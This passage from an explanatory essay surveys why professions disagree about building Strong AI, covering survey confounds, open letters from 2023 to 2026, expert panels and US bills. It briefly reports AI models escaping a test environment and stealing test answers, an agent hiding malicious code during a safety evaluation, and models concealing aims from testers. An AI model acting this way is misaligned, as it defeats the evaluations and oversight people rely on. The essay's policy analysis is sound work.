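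More than four-fifths of the collaborations Roytburg and Miller counted were within one community. That figure is partly a result of labelling authors by keywords, because co-authors share papers. Two people who have written only with each other always receive the same label, however broad their interests.

Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors, in which each person has written with the next. Chains of at most five steps connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random, so the separation is real but moderate. They emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the communities, but a few prolific people hold most research networks together, and the figure was 52.9% even with shuffled labels.

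All twelve conferences in the study are computing conferences or specialist meetings on AI ethics, fairness and security, so the study includes hardly any philosophers or historians who publish mainly in books and humanities journals. The results help explain why critics of AI disagree with each other about what is wrong, but they do little to explain why one profession would want Strong AI and another would not. If the separation within computing is this marked, the separation between AI laboratories and history departments is presumably greater.

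### Gender, age, politics and country

Two professions can also differ because of who belongs to them, without the work or the training having any effect. Suppose that in every field 80% of men and 65% of women approve of developing Strong AI. In a field that is 85% male, the share who approve is

0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 65 = 77.75%

and in a field that is 45% male it is

0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 65 = 71.75%.

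The first field looks six points more favourable, although the approval rate among men is the same in both fields, as is the rate among women.

Gender alone is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap in the Chinese survey. Given the same figures for the share of men in each field, men's and women's answers would have to differ by about 35 points to produce it. Zeng and Sun did not report men's and women's answers within each profession, so we can't calculate how much of the gap gender explains.

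Men and women in AI differ on some questions. Men made up 81% of respondents to the UCL survey. In it, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry, and women agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. These differences concern present harms and may not carry over to Strong AI.

Research on other risks has found a similar pattern, though not in every racial group. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, surveyed 1,275 white and 217 nonwhite Americans. White women saw much higher risks than white men did, but nonwhite men and women saw similar risks, which innate differences between the sexes can't easily explain. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks of Technology?* points out that most scientists are white men, so their position in society,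 as well as their knowledge, may make them less worried. Women and people of colour are more often harmed when a technology goes wrong, and have had less say in whether to use it.

*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997) reports that gender did not explain away the effect of discipline in the nuclear survey. Women saw more risk than men, life scientists saw more than physical scientists, and the two effects added together. Differences in scientific training did not account for the gap between men and women either. If AI is similar, controlling for gender would shrink the gap between the professions but not remove it.

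Age could raise or lower support for developing strong AI. Bostrom's arithmetic implies that older people should accept more risk because they have fewer years to lose, but people close to retirement may see less need for a machine that transforms the world.

Politics may also explain the difference, since humanities scholars may distrust large companies more than engineers do. *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (Rothman and Lichter, 1987) proposed that some elite groups' fear of nuclear power was partly a stand-in for criticism of American society. The Colorado and New Mexico surveys by Jenkins-Smith and colleagues support this only for politicians, since ideology was an important predictor of how much risk legislators saw in nuclear waste, but not of how much scientists saw.

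Paul Slovic's *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) argues that worldviews and values influence scientists' judgements of risk too, especially at the limits of their expertise. Nobody has experience of strong AI, so values probably influence judgements about it more than judgements about nuclear waste, which physicists can measure. A pollster could test the influence of values by asking some respondents about a machine built by a private company and others about the same machine built by a public laboratory. If humanities scholars objected much less to the public laboratory's machine, they would be objecting mostly to the companies.

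Zeng and Sun ran their whole survey in China, so differences between countries can't explain the gap they found. They could explain a gap between Chinese engineers and, say, British philosophers, even if someone attributed it to their professions.

### Alarm inside the frontier labs

Karanam notes that many of the people who warn of catastrophe build AI systems themselves, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work at frontier labs. This counts against the idea that people support whatever pays them, since few people have more to gain from rapid progress. Money may still limit what they ask for. The statement calls for the ability to slow down, which costs a company nothing until somebody uses it. Even then, it might cost the company little if the rule bound every rival equally.

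The labs may attract people who believe that Strong AI is possible and will be enormously powerful, whether or not they approve of it. This would help explain the alarm, since so many lab researchers would be unlikely to want development slowed if the labs attracted only people who approve of Strong AI. In the UCL survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were both keener to develop it quickly and more afraid of losing control of it. Labs that attract such people would have many researchers who are ambitious and many who are afraid, and these would often be the same people.

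The evidence for theories about distance is mixed. As MacKenzie would expect, the people who build the systems have doubts about whether anyone can control them. They seem to have fewer doubts about what the systems will be able to do. In the interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, those at frontier labs were more confident than those at universities that AI would soon automate AI research. If lab researchers are the closest to the technology, Collins's pattern predicts the opposite. A sceptical professor might reply that lab researchers are close to their own products and no longer notice the obstacles.

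Gender and age can't explain a change in views between 2023 and 2026 unless the labs replaced most of their staff. Familiarity with the arguments is a better explanation, because lab leaders encourage their staff to discuss them. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made the main arguments years earlier, when few engineers took much notice. The biggest change between 2023 and 2026 was in what the systems could do, and lab employees saw each improvement first.

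Opinion inside the labs may not have changed as much as the signatures suggest. Some employees may have been worried for years and signed when they first had the chance, and a petition does not show how many colleagues declined to sign. But if better systems did change minds, the engineers and humanities scholars of 2021 were both judging a machine that neither had seen any sign of. The engineers have since seen the newer systems more closely than the scholars have, and this may have made some of them more cautious than the scholars were in 2021.

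## Public statements for and against building it

Much of the alarm among engineers has reached the public through open statements, which are short texts that people sign to show support. The demands in the four best-known statements since 2023 differ greatly.

| Date | What the signatories asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including computer scientists, entrepreneurs and a few well-known humanities scholars |
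| 30 May 2023 | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI become a global priority | Hundreds of AI researchers, heads of frontier labs, philosophers and others |
| 22 October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | More than 100,000 people, including AI researchers, politicians, clergy and celebrities |
| 28 July 2026 | US support for developing the means to slow automated AI research | 1,134 employees of frontier labs at launch, 1,386 later |

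Only the 2025 statement is about whether anyone should build a form of Strong AI, and it covers superintelligence but not AGI.

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published its letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all labs to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, the labs were to agree on safety rules that independent experts would enforce. Other AI research could continue.

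The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the open letter calling for an AI pause, as did the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In the University of Florida's *Weighing the Great AI Pause* (2023), the computer scientist My Thai said the signatories were worried about a race in which nobody fully understands how the systems work, how people will use or misuse them, or how to assess the risks.

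People refused to sign the letter for opposite reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it asked for far too little and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected its premise. He was willing to regulate products that reach the public, but saw no point in slowing research. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Geoffrey Hinton shared much of the concern but still worked for Google, and later said he had not wanted to criticise the company publicly before leaving it.

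No lab adopted the pause. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, before the six-month pause would have ended. The letter did get people talking about the dangers of AI, and some AI researchers wondered who benefited. In a discussion published by AIhub (2023), a website about AI research, Sanmay Das saw some value in keeping the subject in the news but asked what incentives drove the coalitions that produce such letters.

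### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the harms of large language models, as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks to humanity. The paper's title refers to the idea that these models string words together by probability, without understanding what they mean.

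Nine days after the letter appeared, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from computing, and Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, from linguistics, objected to it. They had argued in the paper almost the reverse of what the footnote implied. They saw the danger as coming from companies that deploy these systems and from people who mistake fluent text for understanding, whether or not the systems are intelligent.

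They named three harms that already existed:

1. Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that enrich a few owners.
2. Synthetic text and images spread quickly, reproducing prejudice and making it harder to find reliable information.
3. Power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, which makes inequality worse.

A six-month pause would not have addressed any of these problems. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, data labelers would have earned the same wages, and the owners would have kept their profits. The four authors wanted governments to make companies disclose what data they use and how they build their systems, and to hold companies responsible for the results. They also blamed longtermism for drawing attention to imaginary digital minds.

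The two sides were closer on policy than they sounded. The letter's writers also wanted audits, legal liability for harm and watermarks that identify synthetic media, and the four authors said they agreed with some of these recommendations. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether greater capability is dangerous in itself. If it is, a company that pays fair wages and publishes its data could still train a system it cannot control. Otherwise, a pause on capability addresses the wrong problem, and talk of future minds makes the companies' products sound more impressive than they are.

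Both sides can cite the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, found an unknown software weakness and stole the answers to the test they were taking. The incident makes it hard to call the danger from capable systems imaginary. But a company chose to run the test and built the environment that failed to contain the models, so the incident also fits the four authors' claim that the builders are responsible.

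Both sides of this dispute included people from computing and from other fields. The historian Harari signed the letter, and two of the four people who wrote the reply were computing researchers. The four objected to the letter because they thought it took the companies' ambitions too seriously, but they did not defend building Strong AI.

### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, avoided most of these arguments by asking people to sign a single sentence. The signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not have to agree on how large the risk was or what to do about it.

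Hinton, who had by then left Google, and Bengio both signed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, although none of them had stopped building more capable systems. Other signatories included the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. Dennett was sceptical of grand claims about machine minds but still worried about what machines might do.

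LeCun again disagreed, and Gebru and Bender again considered the subject a distraction. The British Computer Society, a professional body, organised a reply in July 2023. More than 1,300 people signed its letter, which described AI as a force for good and denied that it was an existential threat. Among the well-known statements of 2023, this letter came closest to a petition in favour of building strong AI. However, its signatories supported AI in general, with professional standards for the people who build it, and did not ask for a machine that surpasses people at everything.

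Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded publicly to the one-sentence statement and the following week announced an international summit on AI safety. The statement did not commit any lab to doing anything differently. People who wanted a permanent ban could sign it, and so could people who thought the best way to reduce the risk was for their own careful company to build Strong AI first.

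### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement was much harder for the labs to accept. The signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Both conditions would have to be met, so the public could keep the prohibition in place even if every computer scientist were satisfied.

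Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, but signatories from outside computing got most of the publicity. Harari signed again. The others included Prince Harry; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Paolo Benanti, a Vatican adviser; Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist; and Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The heads of the main frontier labs did not sign. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, objected that nobody could turn such a vague demand into policy. Lawmakers would have to define which systems count as superintelligent before anyone has built one. The first condition is also difficult to meet, because scientists usually learn whether a technology is safe by testing it, and a ban would prevent them from testing superintelligence.

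Supporters could answer that regulators do not let a company open a nuclear power station to find out whether the design is safe. Engineers first have to make the case that it is safe, using smaller tests and a theory of how the reactor works. No comparable theory exists for superintelligence, and the signatories would say this is a reason not to build it yet. Their ban could therefore last for decades, longer than some of them may have intended.

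A person can share the signatories' fear and still think a ban unworkable. The labs continued their work, and Ball later joined OpenAI as its head of strategic futures. By September 2026 he was warning of AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He thought a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

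### The option to slow down

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with signatures from 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

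The signatories asked for the technical and political means to slow automated AI research, not for a slowdown itself. For example, governments would need ways to tell how fast a lab was improving its models and to check that its rivals had slowed too. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later.

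The comments on the statement's website show how much the signatories differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help make it widely known that coordination might be needed, and hoped labs would start designing mechanisms for it themselves. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind expected enormous benefits from the coming intelligence explosion if people first build the tools to pace the riskiest capabilities.

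Some signatories also raised concerns from the humanities and AI ethics. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at the company Inherent, quoted the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg, who held that technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral. Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher known for her work on the ethics of language models, objected to a race without assurances that AI would serve the public interest. Both would have agreed with much of the reply to the 2023 letter, yet they signed a statement about the speed of progress.

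Altman moved in the same direction that summer. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Employees have an obvious reason to ask a government for help if they want their own lab to slow down only when its rivals do.

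### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives expressed more fear in private than in public.

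Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two senior colleagues who publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable models, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. This is his impression of his colleagues, but if he is right, the alarm is not limited to junior staff.

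In an interview, Coxon was more measured about his employer, Anthropic. He said he had not seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he thought the pressure to race would eventually make companies skip steps in oversight. He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive to him, and that it helped people justify pressing on.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement he had signed in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He still wanted the benefits of AI. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of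 such cures or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Anthropic made one commitment that did not depend on its rivals, which was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems so that they could check its safety measures and report incidents. This access would help outsiders judge whether a lab had slowed down, but would not by itself slow the lab.

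Trump rejected a slowdown. Collins (2026), in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, reports that he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, called the warnings fearmongering that would disrupt the global governance of AI, and Beijing compared them to something from a Cold War playbook.

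The Chinese response was partly about how Amodei had made his case. He had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, even though he was inviting China into an agreement. An official could reject that claim and still favour international limits. The response is also poor evidence of what Chinese researchers think, since Zeng had signed both 2023 statements.

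In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the principles include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Members of Congress have proposed their own bills.

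### Whether the warnings were self-serving

Critics offered several reasons why a company might exaggerate the danger of its own products. Saying that a machine could destroy humanity implies that it is very powerful, which attracts investors. Regulation can protect large companies that can afford to comply from smaller ones that can't. And a slowdown that binds every company equally would keep the leading company ahead.

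In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies media and politics at George Washington University, points out that Anthropic had a competitive lead to preserve at the time and was preparing to sell shares. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. That objection would hold even if the industry's leaders were sincere.

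The evidence on motives is mixed. AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint, which would hurt a company about to sell shares, but executives may still have acted out of self-interest if they misjudged the market or hoped to benefit later from looking responsible. Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from raising the company's value. He did still hold shares in OpenAI.

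Cal Newport was more shocked by Coxon's colleagues than by Coxon. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That forecast was wrong, which is a good reason not to treat an insider's confidence as knowledge. But if Hubinger and Marks believe what they wrote, they need a justification for continuing to work at a frontier lab. The usual one is that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead, an argument that is stronger for people working on safety than for those making the models more capable.

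### How experts in different fields responded

The New Zealand Science Media Centre asked experts that week whether a global agreement to slow AI was achievable. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), Andrew Lensen, who teaches artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, said he would love to see one but found it hard to imagine in the current political climate. He compared it to two environmental treaties, saying that countries protected the ozone layer because a clear alternative existed and acting cost relatively little. The Paris Agreement on climate change had neither advantage, he said, and the world missed its target.

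Strong AI looks more like the climate case, because nothing can substitute for a machine that can do everything, and the leading companies and countries would have the most to give up. Lensen wanted New Zealand to work with other middle-sized powers and to set up an AI institute to address both present and existential harms. He also suspected that technology magnates might be promoting talk of extinction for marketing and to keep out competitors.

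The AI lecturer's answer, about treaties, institutions and corporate power, could have come from a political scientist. Karpf, who studies politics, was equally suspicious of the companies but put more faith in regulation, since he thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who had worked on national security, described a fatalistic belief in the industry that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented. He thought this was why its leaders talked about pacing development rather than pausing it indefinitely. The security specialist John Strand told Collins that a country will slow down only if it believes its rival will too.

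All four were discussing whether a slowdown could work and who should control it, and their jobs do not predict their answers very well. Technical experts also disagree about the danger itself. Niusha Shafiabady, an associate professor of computational intelligence, was one of five contributors to *Does AI pose an existential risk?* by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025). She answered with a firm yes, arguing that more capable AI can erode human control. LeCun, who knows the technology at least as well, had rejected such fears for years.

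### Why signatures are not survey results

Unlike a survey, a petition records only the people who agree with it. If 10,000 people at the frontier labs could have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the 1,386 who did would make up about 14%. Support among the 10,000 could then be anywhere from 14%, if all the others disagreed, to 100%, if they all agreed but never got round to signing.

People also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with the question. Hinton kept his name off the March 2023 letter because of his job. Others sign despite doubts, as the psychologist Gary Marcus did with the same letter, which he called imperfect but right in spirit. Early versions of the list of signatories also included false entries for Xi Jinping and LeCun. The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* collected signatures from people at AI companies, so the absence of history professors is not evidence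 of what historians think.

A growing list of signatories does not mean that opinion is changing. *Pacing the Frontier* gained 252 names after its launch, an increase of 22%, but those people may have held the same view in July and heard of the statement later. Organisers also seek out famous signatories for their fame, so Harari's two signatures are good evidence of his own views but not of what other scholars think.

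Pollsters have asked people whether they agree with nearly the same wording as the one-sentence statement on extinction, which is rare for a public statement. A large majority of American voters agreed, but only a minority of Harvard undergraduates did. The list of signatories could not have shown this, because it includes only people who agreed. Comparing the professions would require asking random samples of philosophers, historians and AI researchers about the same sentence.

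Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In another poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

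## How the disagreement reaches expert bodies and law

When governments regulate AI, they appoint panels, listen to companies and campaigners, and vote on bills. They don't usually poll philosophers and engineers, so a profession's views matter more if its members sit on the panels or if a law gives them a say over what companies may build.

### Who sits on the panels

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the EU's AI ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, who later called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness, was a member. When the guidelines came out in April 2019, he complained in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel that only four of the 52 were ethicists and that most of the others came from politics, universities and, above all, industry. The count depends on who qualifies as an ethicist. One member, Virginia Dignum,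 for example, is a computer scientist who works on responsible AI.

Metzinger also described how the membership affected the guidelines. He and a machine learning researcher from the retailer Zalando had drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by governments, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. The last could have covered some forms of Strong AI. According to Metzinger, industry members objected, and the published guidelines replaced the red lines with a milder list of "critical concerns".

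The group also shortened its discussion of AGI. A draft from December 2018 briefly discussed long-term concerns, including artificial consciousness and AGI that improves itself. The final guidelines mention AGI and superintelligence only in a footnote, with the comment that many people consider them unrealistic. Metzinger, who offers an explanation for the weaker text, was on the losing side of the argument. Many ethicists in 2019 also thought AGI was too remote to deserve attention, so a group with 20 ethicists might have cut the same passage. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring, so the guidelines did not settle the matter.

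The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries support. Social scientists have also advised on it, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson for the 2025 edition. That edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks emerging from the most capable systems and drops those sections, though it still covers jobs and adds a section on threats to human autonomy. Bengio chaired both editions, so his profession can't explain the change, though someone who thinks engineers neglect present harms could cite it as an example.

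In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI, over the objections of the United States. Its members include Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's rules exclude military AI and require its reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Under these rules, the panel could not recommend for or against building Strong AI, whatever fields its members came from.

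Yi Zeng, whose 2021 survey compared the professions in China, later co-led the World Internet Conference's international report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its contributors came from universities, technical institutes and at least 19 companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. A few worked at institutions for law or the social sciences, such as the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The report lists contributors' employers but not their disciplines, so some of those at general universities are probably philosophers or lawyers.

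The report ranks crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It describes existential risks as potentially far-reaching but says their possible triggers are not yet well understood. For these risks, it recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, setting limits in advance, and keeping the ability to shut systems down. The companies may have preferred a ranking that leaves their long-term plans alone, but a list of contributors can't show who influenced it. Zeng, who co-led the report, has himself warned about extinction, yet the report does not rank it first.

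These bodies can only advise, but a treaty could give experts far more power, as Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If the NATO countries and China agreed to cap the computing power used to train an AI system, they would need a way to decide when to raise the cap. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end.

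One option is a council of AI safety experts that would have to approve any increase. Governments could ask it whether human extinction over the next 25 years would be substantially less likely with the cap than without it. Finke expects trouble with this because a government might care more about unemployment than the council does, or accept more risk, and would then see the council as a threat to its sovereignty. The council could instead answer a narrower question, such as whether developers can prove mathematically that a system meets certain safety requirements.

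The narrower question suits technical experts better, but it leaves out much of what the professions disagree about. A proof that an AI system will obey its owners would not settle whether a government should accept mass unemployment or who the owners should be. Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

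### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Many critics in AI ethics and the humanities think that warnings about extinction draw policymakers' attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software. In June 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, which examines the editorial, reports that the subject came up at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament before the British summit on AI safety that November. An interviewee from the arts and humanities in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that one reason AGI gets attention is that writers such as Nick Bostrom tell vivid stories about it, which make it easy to discuss even though it isn't necessarily the greatest risk.

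In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. A control group read nothing, while the other participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

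Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, those who read the warnings should take present harms less seriously. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed judgements of present harms, first in the February or May study and then in the June study, which repeated all three measurements.

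| Judgement of present harms | First measurement | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, only the first figure, +0.18, remained statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction claim. The −0.42 supports the claim but just missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051. The larger June study did not reproduce it. The effects that fit that study's data, calculated from its p-value, range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The headlines may therefore have distracted people slightly, but probably less than the May study suggested.

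The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants still considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, but they are weak evidence about legislators. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a committee with time for one bill has to choose. The participants also read only five short texts, while legislators hear the same warnings for months, often from people who want something from them. A better test would compare hearings, budgets and laws before and after the warnings of 2023.

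Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They say people find it hard to think about death on this scale or to relate it to their own lives. In their tests, messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised more concern. If they are right, a politician who wants voters to support limits on Strong AI has a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

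Some American politicians already address catastrophic risks and other AI harms together. Senator Maria Cantwell set out principles for doing so in October 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. The bill cites the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, and also calls for protection for workers, privacy and civil rights. These examples show that lawmakers can combine the two concerns, though a focus on extinction may still sometimes displace attention to other harms.

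In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 editorial in Science, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that technical work alone can't make AI safe. An AI system does its harm or good inside companies, courts and hospitals, so making it safe also requires understanding those institutions. They also thought that no group of experts, least of all technologists, should decide alone which risks count or which values AI should follow.

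A safety researcher could accept all of this and still object that a broader panel won't detect a model that has learned to hide its aims during tests unless someone on the panel knows how. Sociologists may also be no better than engineers at representing the public. Lazar and Nelson's argument is more persuasive about decisions made after the test. An engineer may be able to estimate that a system has a 2% chance of escaping control, but this expertise gives her no special authority to accept that risk for everyone else.

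### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

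The ban may cover far more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. A machine that only matched people would usually be called AGI, so the ban would apply to both kinds of Strong AI, AGI and superintelligence. The definition also includes systems that could easily be modified to reach this level and systems capable of disempowering humanity.

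Today's best models already match skilled people at many tasks, and a court might have to decide whether those tasks amount to a broad range. The bill would also prohibit systems with "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to deceive people and to modify their own functions. The AI agent that hid its malicious code during the British safety evaluation had arguably shown the ability to deceive. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, but how much AI it would stop depends on how officials and judges interpret these definitions.

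The bill that comes closest to what many critics in the humanities want would still rely on technical specialists, because a board of AI experts would give the new department independent scientific and technical advice. These experts would have less power over Strong AI than scientists would under the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. That statement would allow a prohibition to end after scientific consensus and public support, while only Congress could lift the bill's permanent ban.

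Support for the bill doesn't divide neatly by profession either. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for acting but asked for a more measured approach.

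Before the bill appeared, Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked over 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it, including a majority of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% could include many people who wanted only the pause. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

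### Three bills that would allow it under conditions

By early December 2026 Congress had three other serious proposals for regulating the most capable AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require companies to have their models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Main conditions for developers | Who would evaluate models |
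|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, with possible limits on the pace of progress | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

None of the three prohibits Strong AI as such. They allow companies to keep developing more capable systems as long as they meet the conditions. A company could comply with a rule about release and still build a superintelligence only for internal use. The SAFE AI Act deals with this better than a release licence alone would, because the evaluators would test models before a company uses them internally.

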